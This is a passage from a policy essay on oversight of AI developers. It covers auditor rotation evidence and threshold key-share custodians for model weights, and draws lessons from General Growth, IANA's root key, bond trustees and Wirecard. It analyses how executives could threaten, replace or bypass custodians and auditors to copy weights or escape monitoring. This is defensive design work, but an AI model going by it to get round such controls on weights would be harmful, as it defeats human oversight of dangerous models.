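Congress considered firm rotation after Enron and asked GAO to study it. Based on survey answers, GAO estimated that changing auditors could add costs equal to 43% to 128% of the usual annual audit fee in the first year. Audit fees were about 0.04% of a large company's operating expenses, so the highest estimate would raise those expenses by about 0.05%. GAO was fairly certain of the costs but much less certain of the benefits, and it advised regulators to wait and see how well the other post-Enron reforms worked.

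The PCAOB (2011) reopened the question that August, when its chairman said that any serious discussion had to address "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor." WilmerHale's *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project* describes strong objections from companies, their audit committees and the accounting firms. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation or telling companies to use specific auditors, but the Senate had not taken up the bill, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The PCAOB dropped the idea even though no such law had been enacted. Posner's *PCAOB Nixes Mandatory Auditor Rotation* reports that the chairman said in February 2014 that the board had no active project on term limits.

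The EU, by contrast, made rotation mandatory after the 2008 financial crisis. The original proposal would have required companies to change audit firms every six years. The final version, which took effect in June 2016, set the limit at ten years and allowed extensions.

Neither the EU nor the US had changed its position by mid-2026. Commissioner Albuquerque said for the European Commission that there was no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules (*Closing keynote speech by Commissioner Albuquerque at the IESBA Ethics and Independence Conference*, 2025). An EU consultation in April 2026 concerned the supervision of auditors (Forvis Mazars, *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee?*, 2026). The SEC was reviewing its independence rules, but its chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied that it wanted to weaken them (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels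 Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026). Hohl had recently heard from a company that said the existing rules left it with no choice of auditor. Firm rotation would make that problem worse by ruling out one more firm.

### What happened in Italy

Italy adopted audit firm rotation in 1975 and applied it to all listed companies from the mid-1980s. A company appointed its auditor for three years and could renew the appointment twice, so the auditor could hope for renewal during its first six years but not during its last three.

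Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta used this arrangement to study 171 companies between 1985 and 2004. They looked for signs of inflated profits in working capital, which is mostly stock and unpaid customer bills, minus what the company owes its suppliers. If a company needed $20 million of working capital to support $100 million of sales, it should need about $22 million to support $110 million. If it reports $25 million, the extra $3 million might be stock that nobody will buy or bills that customers will never pay. Companies reported more cautiously in an auditor's last three years, when its contract could not be renewed. The unexplained amount was lower by 1.2% of sales in those years than in the auditor's first three.

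But auditors also know a company best in their last three years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, also found that the quality of Italian companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later. They concluded the opposite, that rotation does harm because it keeps replacing experienced auditors with inexperienced ones.

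The two papers largely agree about what happened but disagree about why. In the simplest comparisons by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, the accounts hardly differed between the first and second three-year terms. If auditors were gradually learning about the client, a difference should have appeared by then, so this favours the explanation that renewals were the problem. However, the suspensions of audit partners by Italy's market regulator look more like a result of inexperience, since 58% of those suspended were in their first three years with the client, although those years made up only 39% of the sample.

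Neither paper can show whether Italy would have been better off without rotation, because every listed company was subject to it. Over 18 years, a company that changes audit firms every nine years spends six years with a firm that is in its first three years there, while a company that never changes spends three at most. Rotation improves audits overall only if the gain from the last terms outweighs the loss from those extra early years.

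Fees may add to the early pressure. Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that new auditors charged 16% less than normal while working 17% more hours, or about 28% less per hour. They later recovered the discount by charging more than normal. An auditor that has lost money to win a client has a strong reason to keep it for the next few years. Departing auditors charged 7% extra in their final year, but they didn't reduce their effort, although GAO's survey suggested they might.

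In 2006 Italy replaced renewable terms for audit firms with a single nine-year term and required a new partner after six years. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020) used data from 2006 to 2012 to separate the effects of changing partners and changing firms. A new partner was associated with a 26% to 36% reduction in the paper's measures of manipulated earnings. A new firm brought no measurable further improvement. Investors also seemed to trust a company's earnings more after a change of partner and less after a change of firm.

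Firm rotation may be unnecessary. Another possibility, raised by Horton and colleagues, is that partners do better work because they know a rival firm will eventually see it. They cite research by Gipper, Hail and Leuz that found no benefit from partner rotation in the United States, where companies don't have to change audit firms. This gives some support to the second explanation, but Italy and the United States differ in many other ways.

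### Spain, South Korea and the EU since 2016

Spain once required companies to rotate audit firms, but it repealed the rule before the first rotations were due. *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*, by Carrera, Gómez-Aguilar and colleagues, uses parliamentary hearings and newspapers to establish that no Spanish firm ever had to rotate. Opponents of rotation nevertheless used to cite Spain as a country that had tried it and dropped it. Researchers also compared Spanish audits from 1991 to 1994, when the rule was in force, with audits from 1995 to 2000, after its repeal, and found no significant difference in quality. At most, this comparison shows that the distant prospect of rotation had little effect.

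The South Korean evidence is more favourable. Kim and Yi found less earnings manipulation after the regulator forced suspect companies to change auditors. However, the regulator also chose the new auditor, so the improvement may have come from taking that choice away from the company. Companies singled out for suspicious accounts would also tend to look more normal a year or two later, even with the same auditor.

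American studies mostly concern companies that changed auditors voluntarily. One found that fraud was more likely during an auditor's first three years. That might be because new auditors miss fraud, or because companies with something to hide change auditors more often. Much of the disagreement in this research comes from treating voluntary changes as if they were scheduled. Most of the rest comes from measuring audit quality by a company's accounts, which depend on the company as much as on its auditor.

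We have learned more about audit fees than audit quality from research on the EU since 2016. In *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation*, Basioudis, Cuellar-Fernández and Garcia Lacalle studied listed Spanish companies from 2011 to 2018. Companies changed auditors much more often after the mandatory rotation reform. New audit firms offered large discounts, as they had before the reform, and companies paid their auditors less for other services. Basioudis and colleagues conclude that audit firms are willing to absorb the cost of getting to know a new client to win its business.

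Rotation has not opened up the market. Thomadakis (2025), in *A decade of EU audit reform*, reports that the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly and a few firms remain dominant. The reform may not have caused this, but a company that has to leave one of the four largest firms can easily move to another of the four. Albuquerque said stakeholder feedback suggested the reform had improved quality, independence and competition, but a study summarised in slides from the World Bank (2024) found that stakeholders were split on whether auditors had become more independent.

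Overall, the case for changing the lead partner is stronger than the case for changing the firm. But AI auditing is a very thin market, and a theoretical paper by Gietzmann and Sen, which Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta summarise, finds that firm rotation is worth its costs in thin markets, where each auditor depends heavily on a few clients.

### Four auditors and three developers

Suppose only four firms, W, X, Y and Z, are competent to audit three AI developers, A, B and C. Each firm has enough specialists for one developer at a time. Terms last two years, and a firm must wait at least one year before returning to the same developer.

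| Term | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C | Without a client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–28 | W | X | Y | Z |
| 2029–30 | X | Y | Z | W |
| 2031–32 | Y | Z | W | X |
| 2033–34 | Z | W | X | Y |

This is possible in theory, with W returning to A in 2035, but the developers have little choice. Once A and B have picked their new auditors in 2029, C has only one or two firms left. GAO similarly warned that large American companies might have "1 or 2 real choices" under rotation.

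Suppose one of the developers buys Z, as OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire. Only two schedules are then possible for 2029. Either X audits A, Y audits B and W audits C, or Y audits A, W audits B and X audits C. If X has been consulting for A, and W for B, independence rules forbid both schedules, so there is no permitted way to assign the auditors at the first rotation.

A broader cooling-off period would leave too few auditors even without these conflicts. To protect their trade secrets, developers might insist that an auditor wait a year before working for any other developer. At the start of 2029, firms W, X and Y would all be waiting, and Z could take only one developer. The other two developers would have no auditor for a year. Staggering the terms would spread the gaps out but not close them, because four firms that can each work only two years in every three would cover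 an average of 2.67 of the three developers.

If AI auditing resembles Italian accounting, where new auditors' weak period lasted three years, two-year terms would also end before any auditor got past it. AI may differ, because much of what an auditor learns about a particular model becomes useless when the next one replaces it. But the auditor also learns where the developer keeps its records, which monitors tend to fail and which employees will speak frankly, and that knowledge lasts longer.

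Rotation also leaves much of the financial pressure in place. Suppose each audit pays $3 million a year, and in 2028 W discovers that A's monitors miss most sabotage attempts. W will soon lose A as a client whatever it reports, but B and C are choosing their auditors for 2029 and 2030, and each contract is worth $6 million. Three of the four audit firms will get work, so W might start with a 75% chance of winning a contract. If a harsh report on A cuts that to 50%, the report costs W an expected $1.5 million. W also knows that A could hire it again in 2031.

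This is still better than letting A alone decide whether W keeps its income. B may welcome criticism of a competitor, and a developer with good safeguards may want a strict auditor to confirm them. But a developer with weak safeguards will prefer a lenient auditor, and auditors will know that a reputation for leniency wins its business. Only assigning auditors to developers, instead of letting developers choose them, would remove this pressure.

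AI auditors also have less reason than accountants to fear exposure by a successor, unless developers keep the evidence. An accountant who takes over an audit starts from the balances the previous firm approved. An AI auditor who takes over in 2029 may find that the developer has retired its 2028 model. If the new auditor gets worse results, the old one can say that the model has changed. Developers would therefore have to keep old checkpoints, logs and test records, and let the new auditor rerun a sample of the old tests.

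A single term of five or six years, with a new lead evaluator halfway through, would probably suit AI better than two-year terms. The auditor would have time to learn and would not be seeking renewal from that developer. Some evaluation organisations may be too small to have a second person who can lead the work, but they could borrow one from another organisation for the second half.

### Fixed terms for custodians

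Fixed terms make more sense for custodians than for auditors, because a custodian can do the job with less knowledge of the company. Suppose a custodian earns $100,000 a year on a renewable three-year contract. If she refuses a request from the chief executive near the end of the contract, she may lose a renewal worth $300,000. With a single six-year term, she would have no renewal to lose, provided the company can't remove her early. Italy gave its auditors a single nine-year term in 2006. The custodian may still hope for a job at the company afterwards, so her contract should include a cooling-off period.

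Short terms would be a mistake even if they weren't renewable, because each vacancy gives the company another chance to choose someone compliant. In the arrangement with five key shares and a quorum of three, the company holds two shares and three custodians hold one each, so the company needs only one custodian who never refuses. If each new custodian has a 10% chance of being that compliant, six-year terms require six appointments over twelve years, with a 47% chance that at least one appointee is compliant. Two-year terms require 18 appointments over the same period, which raises the chance to 85%.

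In both cases, a compliant custodian is in place about 27% of the time on average, so short terms are no worse for routine decisions. But a chief executive who wants to copy the weights needs only one opportunity and can wait for it.

Each replacement also means reissuing the key shares. A key share is only a number, so if a departing custodian kept a copy and passed the number on, two people would have the same share. Instead, the company can draw a new random curve that gives the same key and hand every holder a new point on it as their share. Old points don't combine with new ones, but any three old points still reveal the key. If the company had kept its own two, it would need only one former custodian who had kept a copy. After twelve years, there would be 15 former custodians to ask under two-year terms and three under six-year terms.

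Encrypting the weights again under a new key is safer, but somebody has to decrypt them first, which creates a chance to copy them. Outsiders would also have trouble confirming that the company had destroyed every copy encrypted with the old key. Both problems recur at every replacement, which is another reason to make replacements less often.

Replacing all three custodians on the same day every six years would limit reissues, but it would let one chief executive choose the whole group. Staggered terms, with one vacancy every two years, would avoid that but require three times as many reissues. Staggering achieves little while the company needs only one compliant custodian. If the company held one share and four outsiders held the rest, the company would need two compliant custodians, and a new chief executive would have to wait for a second vacancy.

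## When a paid custodian has reason to refuse

Long fixed terms give the company fewer chances to appoint someone compliant, but even an honest custodian has to be willing to refuse when it matters. Suppose a company has given all five key shares to outsiders, any three of whom can unlock the model's weights. One custodian is a retired judge who earns $200,000 a year. The chief executive asks the five to unlock the weights so that a small team can run the model on new machines. The judge asks whether the usual monitoring will run there, gets a vague answer and declines.

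### From refusal to replacement

If a custodian refuses, the company will probably start by arguing with her. Its executives may tell her that a competitor is about to overtake them or that customers are suffering, and she can check very little of this. They may also be right, so a good custodian has to be willing to change her mind.

If arguing fails, someone may mention that the judge's contract is up for renewal in December. A threat like this can affect her judgment as well as her finances. Smith School of Business describes a study in which experienced auditors considered corrections to a client's accounts. In one version, the client told them to waive further corrections and linked their future engagement to its merger talks. Client pressure affected how much the auditors cared about managing the relationship. Under similar pressure, the judge may find the chief executive's explanation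 more convincing than she did in March.

The company can then dismiss the custodian, which might attract attention, or wait until December and not renew her contract. Not renewing is easier to defend because the company doesn't have to give a reason.

Finally, the company gives her share, or a new one, to somebody else. Her successor will probably know why she left. Research on opinion shopping summarised by the American Accounting Association found that companies that shopped and changed auditors misstated their accounts more often than companies that didn't shop, but shoppers that kept their auditors did not. One explanation is that new auditors have start-up costs to recover. A custodian has few such costs, but a company that has just been refused will presumably look for someone less likely to refuse.

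### What a refusal costs

The judge refuses if

*R* > *p* × *F* + *L*

where *R* is the value she puts on refusing, *p* is the chance that refusing costs her the post, *F* is the fees still to come, and *L* is the business she would lose elsewhere. *R* includes her sense of duty, her reputation and the liability she avoids by not consenting. Putting a dollar value on duty is crude, but *R* only has to represent how much she would give up rather than consent. It will be much higher for a request to remove the guardrails than for a request to move the model to another data centre.

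Suppose the custodian expects to serve five more years if she causes no trouble, and that refusing would lose her $100,000 of work from other AI developers. The table compares a contract renewed every year with a six-year contract that has five years left. The company paid the full fee for the six-year contract at the start and cannot take it back.

| | Annual renewal | Prepaid fixed term |
|---|---|---|
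| Fees for the next five years | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Chance that refusing costs her those fees | 60% | 0% |
| Expected loss of fees | $600,000 | $0 |
| Lost business elsewhere | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| She refuses if *R* is more than | $700,000 | $100,000 |

If the custodian values refusing at $400,000, she consents under annual renewal and refuses under the prepaid term. But if the wording of the prepaid contract gives the company a 40% chance of recovering the $1 million by arguing that her refusal was a breach, her threshold rises to $500,000 and she consents.

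Evidence from auditing suggests that these costs are real. In *Costs Associated With Going-Concern-Modified Audit Opinions*, Carey, Geiger and O'Connell (2008) studied Australian companies whose auditors first warned between 1994 and 1997 that the companies might not survive. These companies were more likely to change auditors than similarly troubled companies that got clean opinions. Their auditors also lost proportionately more fees, although these losses include fees from clients that failed as well as clients that left.

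Critical auditors can lose business from other companies too. Cowle and Rowe (2019), in *Don't make me look bad*, studied American audit offices that had reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. For each additional report, an office's client growth over the next year was 2.2% lower and its fee growth was 6.1% lower, even excluding criticised clients that left. The effect was stronger when the criticised client was larger. For a security firm acting as a custodian, *L* could therefore be bigger than the custody fee. A firm with $5 million in other income would lose $300,000 if refusing reduced that income by 6%.

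A professional's reputation may still be worth more than one client's fees, as the rating agencies argued before 2008. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found some support for this among 2,439 financially troubled American companies. Local offices of the largest accounting firms were more likely to warn that a company might fail if it was one of their bigger clients. Reynolds and Francis argue that a bad audit of a prominent client would expose the office to more lawsuits and do more damage to its reputation.

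This is good evidence that people don't always give in to whoever pays them. But in the full sample of 6,747 companies, a client averaged only about 8% of its audit office's business, measured by the office's clients' sales. Investors can also sue auditors over the public opinions they sign, whereas a custodian's consent may stay secret. Unless outsiders can learn how each custodian answered, she risks only her reputation with AI developers, some of whom will prefer custodians who say yes. Publishing the answers after a delay would give her more reason to protect her reputation with everyone else.

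### Three refusals out of five

With five shares and a quorum of three, three refusals keep the weights locked. If each custodian refuses independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least three refusals is

10*q*³(1 − *q*)² + 5*q*⁴(1 − *q*) + *q*⁵.

If *q* is 0.7, the three terms are 0.309, 0.360 and 0.168, so the block holds about 84% of the time. If *q* is 0.3, it holds about 16% of the time. A single custodian would block the request 70% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second, so the quorum makes firm custodians more effective and weak ones less so. Adding custodians strengthens this effect. With nine shares and a quorum of five, the figures are 90% and 10%.

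Payment terms could raise the chance that a custodian refuses from 0.3 to 0.7. Suppose 30% of potential custodians value refusing at more than $700,000, and 70% value it at more than $100,000. Under the contracts in the table, moving everyone from annual renewal to prepaid terms would then raise the chance of a block from 16% to 84%, with the same people and the same fees.

These figures also depend on the company holding no shares. If the company keeps two and outsiders hold three, every outsider has to refuse, which happens 34% of the time when *q* is 0.7 and 3% when *q* is 0.3.

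### Five custodians with one paymaster

The calculation assumes that custodians decide independently, which is unlikely if the same company pays all five, because it can threaten them all at once.

Suppose each custodian refuses an improper request with probability 0.9 if the company makes no threat and 0.3 if it threatens not to renew anyone who refuses. If the company makes the threat one time in three, each custodian refuses 70% of the time on average. The block holds 99% of the time without a threat and 16% with one, or about 72% overall. An outsider who knew only the 70% average would expect it to hold 84% of the time. The 16% matters most, because a chief executive who badly wants the weights is the most likely to make threats.

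Custodians also influence one another. Refusing is valuable partly because it can stop something harmful, but one refusal may not be enough. Say the judge's $400,000 is $320,000 for keeping the weights locked plus $80,000 for not taking part herself. If she hears that three others have agreed, her refusal no longer keeps the weights locked, so only the $80,000 remains and she may consent even on a prepaid contract. The company can exploit this by approaching the most compliant custodians first and telling the rest how they answered. If each custodian expects the others to give in, all five might consent to something that most of them would have refused if deciding alone.

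Sealed answers, opened together, would prevent the company from doing this, but not from threatening all five beforehand. Preventing such a threat would require reducing the company's power over their income or their posts.

### How a veto becomes a delay

A refusal has little effect if the company can replace the custodians who refused. When exactly three custodians refuse, the company needs to replace only one of them with someone compliant to break the block. This table shows how often the original block survives.

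| Refusing custodians replaced | Each refuses with probability 0.7 | Each refuses with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 16% |
| One | 53% | 3% |
| Two | 17% | 0.2% |
| Three | 0% | 0% |

The company can replace a custodian's share in several ways. If its own staff can create a valid share, perhaps because they kept a backup of the key, the custodians never had a veto. If the contract requires a departing custodian to hand her share to her successor, dismissing her transfers her vote. She could refuse to hand it over, but refusing would have to matter enough to her to risk a lawsuit as well as dismissal.

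The safest systems require a quorum of existing holders to take part in any reissue. Three refusals then block the reissue too, but only until the next routine unlocking, when the company could re-encrypt the weights. Hardware that never releases readable weights might prevent that, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cautions that hardware custody alone is not a complete solution.

The internet's domain name system, which translates names such as iana.org into numerical addresses, has replaceable key holders. A master key signs the records at the top of the system so that computers can detect forgeries. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022), each of the two sites where staff use this key has seven outside holders, and three must take part in a signing. But each holder's card stays in a deposit box at the operator's site, and the holder takes home only a metal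 key to the box. If that key is unavailable, the procedure is for staff to force the box open.

*Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) mentions that the operator drilled open the boxes of two holders who resigned. When the pandemic stopped holders from travelling in 2020, the operator considered drilling more boxes. Damas, one of the holders, thought forcing the boxes open was the least desirable option but also the most likely. Sergey Myasoedov objected on a mailing list that using the cards without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the system. In the end, four of the seven holders sent their credentials to stand-ins, and only the operator's staff attended in person.

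Davies says that these holders mainly guard against undetected access, since the operator can replace the key if it learns of misuse. That reasoning doesn't work for model weights, because replacing the key has no effect on copies already made.

A notice period sets a minimum length for a custodian's refusal. If the company must give 90 days' notice and she keeps her share until then, a block with exactly three refusals lasts at least 90 days. The delay is useful only if someone with the authority to act learns of the refusal, so the contract should let her explain her reasons to the board and a regulator. Limiting how quickly the company can replace custodians would also help. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* allows at most one holder at a signing site to retire for length of service at each regular ceremony, and a holder who resigns stays until a successor takes over.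 If an AI company could replace only one custodian a quarter, ending a block with four refusals would take two replacements, and ending one with five would take three.

Requiring the current custodians' consent to reissue would do more. Suppose three of the five must approve any replacement, including their own. If three have refused to unlock the weights, the other two can't replace them, so their refusal stands. Four custodians could still remove a fifth who refused alone. But three acting together could entrench themselves, so some neutral body would need the power to remove them for misconduct.

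The contract would also have to define emergencies in advance, because a company that badly wanted its weights would be tempted to call the custodian's refusal an emergency. The operator of the internet's key had always been able to work with fewer holders in a disaster, but Davies admits that nobody had clearly defined what would trigger this.

### Careless, mistaken and greedy custodians

Unpaid custodians would have no fees to lose, but few people will do the job for years without pay. An AI company might need an answer within hours and would want the custodian to investigate the request first. The internet's key holders receive no salary. According to IANA's *Travel Support for Trusted Community Representatives*, they can claim travel costs and a $300 stipend for each ceremony, and the first holders paid their own way until 2014. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists 21 current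 holders, four of whom have served since 2010. But most of their work is planned months ahead, and those who attend signings usually go once or twice a year.

Custodians can also lose their shares. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research needed all three of its election trustees to decrypt the votes. One of them, Moti Yung, lost his key, and the association had to void the election, as Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports. The association then decided to require only two of the three keys, according to heise online's *WTF*.

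If each of three trustees has a 2% chance of losing a key, a system that needs all three keys has a 5.9% chance of failure, while one that needs any two has a 0.12% chance. Requiring any three of five keys lowers the chance below 0.01%. An association can hold another election, but *AI Security Priorities* estimates that replacing a leading AI model would require hundreds of millions of dollars in training. Paying custodians doesn't stop them from losing their key shares, so a company should rely on spare shares and regular checks that all custodians still have theirs.

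A custodian may also refuse when she should consent. Prepayment makes this more likely, because she can't lose her fees by refusing but might face a lawsuit for consenting. The quorum protects the company from isolated mistakes. If each of the five custodians independently makes a wrongful refusal 10% of the time, three or more will wrongly refuse the same request less than 1% of the time. The quorum offers much less protection if all five rely on the same mistaken audit. Custodians should have to give written reasons by a deadline, and the company should be able to appeal to someone it doesn't appoint.

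Some custodians might hold out for money. Aier, Jones and Schroeder (2013) argue that when an auditor's engagement has a fixed end, bargaining power shifts from the client to the auditor, who can then charge more. A custodian with a secure term would have similar power. If a delay costs the company $5 million a day, three custodians acting together could demand far more than their annual fees. A single custodian has little leverage, because the company needs only three of the other four to cooperate.

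The company can also offer the custodians money. Under a prepaid term, a $400,000 consulting contract would raise the judge's threshold from $100,000 to $500,000, and she would consent. The custody contract should therefore forbid any payment beyond the fixed fee, whichever side proposes it, and its cooling-off period should cover consulting as well as jobs.

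## What paid trustees and veto-holders have done under pressure

The retired judge who refused the chief executive is invented, but lenders and investors have relied on people in her position for decades. Companies pay outsiders to vote on whether a subsidiary may file for bankruptcy, or to look after bondholders' interests. The record of what these people did is patchy, but it includes several ways of losing a veto that have little to do with fees.

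### The managers General Growth dismissed

General Growth Properties owned shopping centres across the United States and held many of them in separate subsidiaries, each with its own mortgage. A lender to one centre didn't want debts elsewhere in the group to force it into bankruptcy. Many subsidiaries' operating agreements therefore required two "independent managers" and allowed a bankruptcy filing only if all the managers, including those two, agreed in writing.

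The agreements disqualified anyone who earned money from the group, except professional independent managers receiving their customary fees. General Growth got its managers from Corporation Service Company, which supplied at least two people who sat on the boards of more than 150 subsidiaries. According to *In re General Growth Properties, Inc* (2009), the opinion of the federal bankruptcy court in New York, the firm seemed to provide managers the way it provided clerical filing services. Neither manager appeared to have real estate expertise.

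By early 2009 General Growth could not refinance its debts and was considering bankruptcy for the whole group. Effective 4 March, it replaced the supplier's managers on many of the boards with Charles Cremens and John Howard, who had experience of restructuring. They voted to file, and 388 companies in the group entered bankruptcy in April. The letter telling the supplier about the dismissals listed 159 subsidiaries and was dated 16 April, the day of the first filings. For six weeks the dismissed managers had believed they still held a veto that had passed to their replacements.

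General Growth's president said the subsidiaries needed managers who understood the capital markets and had time to study the problem. The company had kept the firing of the previous managers secret to avoid publicity about its plans, and no contract required it to tell them. Several lenders asked the court to dismiss the bankruptcy cases, partly because of what the court called an "admittedly surreptitious firing".

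The court refused, for two main reasons. First, nothing in the documents stopped an owner from replacing independent managers, and the replacements met the documents' definition of independent. Second, the managers had no duty to block a bankruptcy, and lenders who thought a manager could serve "solely for the purpose of voting 'no'" were mistaken. To the extent "permitted by law", the managers' agreements required them to consider only the interests of the subsidiary and its creditors. But Delaware law, which governed their duties, requires directors of a solvent company to act for the company and its shareholders, and the ultimate shareholder was General Growth.

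The supplier's two managers still sat on some of the other boards, where they voted for bankruptcy, so General Growth may not have needed to dismiss anyone. This makes the case weaker evidence about retention power than it first appears. The votes also strengthen the evidence that the lenders had misunderstood what they were getting.

An AI company's custodian could be in the same position. If she is legally a director, or if her contract requires her to act in the company's interests, she may have to consent to a dangerous request that would make the company a lot of money. To prevent this, the contract has to name the people she is protecting and give her a duty to them that holds even when the company disagrees. The company could also use General Growth's excuse. If it had appointed a retired judge and she refused a request, it could replace her that week and claim that it needed a custodian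 who understands computing.

The lenders lost little, because they kept their claims on the buildings and continued to receive interest. General Growth's restructuring terms in December 2009 also included a 1% fee for their forbearance, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2009). Nobody could compensate the public in this way if an executive copied a dangerous model.

### Notice, cause and a $100 million guarantee

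Lawyers quickly began fixing the contracts. Ropes & Gray (2009), another law firm, predicted that lenders and rating agencies would demand advance notice of any change of managers. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Integration and Securitization* argued for notice and for removal only with cause, so that a parent company couldn't replace a director just to get a more willing one.

Law Insider's *Common use of Independent Director Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause of this kind. The borrower may remove an independent director only for listed reasons and after giving the lender five business days' written notice. The clause also limits the duties the director owes to the borrower's owners and the rest of the group, which addresses the New York court's second reason.

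Five days' notice is useful to a lender because it is enough time to get to court, and the lender has millions of dollars at stake and a lawyer on call. An AI company that promised five days' notice before replacing a custodian would have to give it to a party with a similar motive to act, such as a regulator or an insurer, and give that party a right to sue. Otherwise the notice might reach only people who can complain but can't sue.

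William McInerney, a finance lawyer who reviewed the case in 2010, advised lenders to insist on well-qualified independent directors from the start, because a parent company would find it harder to justify replacing them. He also recommended guarantees under which somebody other than the borrower pays if the borrower files for bankruptcy. But some of the investors who bought the hotel chain Extended Stay in 2007 had signed such a guarantee, for up to $100 million, and the chain filed anyway. The guarantee was only about 1.4% of the more than $7 billion of debt involved in the purchase. A penalty for bypassing custodians would have to be far larger, relative to the value of the AI model, to have much effect.

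### Ignoring the veto, or going round it

In an Illinois case, the property company 301 W North Avenue filed for bankruptcy without its independent manager's consent. The lender had required the company's two-person board to include one independent manager whom it found acceptable. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the person chosen also served more than 500 other entities. Someone who worked 1,800 hours a year and divided them equally would have about three and a half hours a year for each.

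The company didn't pay its mortgage when it came due. The day before a hearing on the lender's foreclosure, the company filed for bankruptcy, and its other manager stated under oath that he had authority to file. In January 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the bankruptcy case at the lender's request.

The court upheld the veto partly because the independent manager owed the company duties of loyalty and care, and because a staffing agreement required the company to let the manager investigate matters before the board. According to the law firm Windels Marx's *Bankruptcy Judge Upholds Lender-Imposed Independent Manager Consent Requirement for Borrower's Bankruptcy Filing*, the court distinguished two earlier cases in which courts had refused to enforce a creditor's power to block a bankruptcy. The law remains unsettled, as Jones Day's *Chapter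 11 Filing Without Consent of Independent Director Dismissed as Unauthorized* (2025) shows, and an appeal was filed in January 2025.

General Growth won after replacing its managers, while the Illinois company lost after ignoring its manager. This gives some reason to think that the power to replace custodians is more dangerous than open defiance of them, since a replacement leaves the paperwork in order. However, the Illinois case is weak evidence of whether paid managers will resist pressure, because it was the lender who contested the bankruptcy. The court could also dismiss that bankruptcy, but a judge can't undo the copying of a model's weights, so a custodian's veto needs to be built into the encryption as well as the contract.

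Managers have also got around a veto without breaking it. In the 1997 *Kingston Square* case, which the New York court discussed, the veto covered only bankruptcy filings by the companies themselves, so managers colluded with creditors, who filed against the companies instead. The court hearing the case found this "suggestive of bad faith" but let the bankruptcies continue because the purpose was to preserve value. Custodians who control the finished weights would have a similar problem if the company kept an unencrypted checkpoint from the last week of training, which might be nearly as capable.

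### Trustees who waited for instructions

When a company sells bonds to thousands of investors, it chooses a trustee, usually a bank, to act for them, and agrees the fee with it. In mortgage securities, the fee comes out of the homeowners' payments, so investors bear the cost, but the sponsor that puts the deal together picks the trustee and will soon pick one for its next deal. The trustee's main power is to enforce promises. If the sponsor said that every loan met certain standards, the trustee may be able to make it buy back the loans that didn't.

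The US Congress regulated bond trustees in the Trust Indenture Act of 1939. One harm it identified arises when the borrower "fails to provide a trustee to protect and enforce the rights" of investors (U.S. Code, 2015). The Act bars the borrower, and anyone who controls it or is under common control with it, from serving as trustee.

Its rule on other conflicts is much weaker. For instance, a trustee might also lend money to the borrower and so compete with the bondholders it represents. Since a 1990 reform, such a conflict has mattered only once there is a default. The trustee then has 90 days from discovering the conflict to end it or resign, and it may stay if the default is cured or waived in that time. If it resigns, the U.S. Code requires the borrower to take prompt steps to have a successor appointed.

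Waiting until a default to require independence makes some sense, because a trustee does little before then beyond passing on payments, and borrowers save money by using a bank they already know. But by the time the trustee has to be independent, it may have spent ten years as the borrower's banker. The rule also assumes that bondholders can wait three months. A custodian of model weights might get an improper request without warning and have an hour to answer it, so she must be free of conflicts before she takes the job.

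Under U.S. law, trustees must tell bondholders within 90 days about any default they know of. They may withhold notice of a default, unless it concerns a missed payment, for as long as their directors or responsible officers decide in good faith that doing so is in the bondholders' interests. Because trustees only have to report defaults they know of, they have a reason not to look for them.

In 2014, a group of investors including BlackRock and PIMCO sued six large trustee banks over more than 2,000 mortgage trusts. They alleged that the banks had known that huge numbers of loans did not meet the sponsors' promises and had done almost nothing about it. The banks replied that their contracts limited them to listed administrative tasks until a formal default. They said they had no duty to look for bad loans, and typically had to act only if holders of at least a quarter of the securities told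 them to and offered to cover the cost.

This defence had merit, because investors could read the contracts before they bought and had paid little for the trustee. In December 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the Trust Indenture Act didn't apply to a large class of mortgage securities, which left investors more dependent on those contracts. The court also held that they would have to prove a trustee's failures loan by loan and trust by trust. Some cases survived, and some banks settled.

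The fees help explain the inaction. Suppose a trustee earns $50,000 a year, or 0.005% of a $1 billion pool of 4,000 loans. Checking every loan file at $200 each would cost $800,000, or sixteen years of fees. It would also annoy a sponsor that might otherwise bring the trustee another ten deals. Even a trustee with no interest in future business would hesitate to spend that much of its own money.

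An AI company could create the same problem by accident. It might pay a custodian $100,000 a year, a fee that covers a monthly phone call, and expect her to pay for experts herself when she investigates a suspicious request. Her contract should give her a separate budget that she can spend without the company's permission. It should also leave out the standard clause that protects trustees who rely on a certificate from one of the borrower's officers. A custodian bound by such a clause might have to release her share as soon as the chief executive certified that the guardrails were on.

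### Thirteen letters for Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. The money was supposed to be in escrow, held by a third party until agreed conditions were met. For several years the supposed holder was Citadelle Corporate Services, a small accounting firm in Singapore. Its director, R. Shanmugaratnam, only had to confirm in writing to Wirecard's auditors how much he held, and he could have refused to sign.

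Instead, between March 2016 and April 2018, he signed thirteen letters falsely stating that Citadelle held more than €1.1 billion. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) reports that a court found he had meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors. He wanted to keep a business relationship with two Wirecard executives and with James O'Sullivan, a British businessman whose companies were already Citadelle's clients. O'Sullivan had instigated five of the letters.

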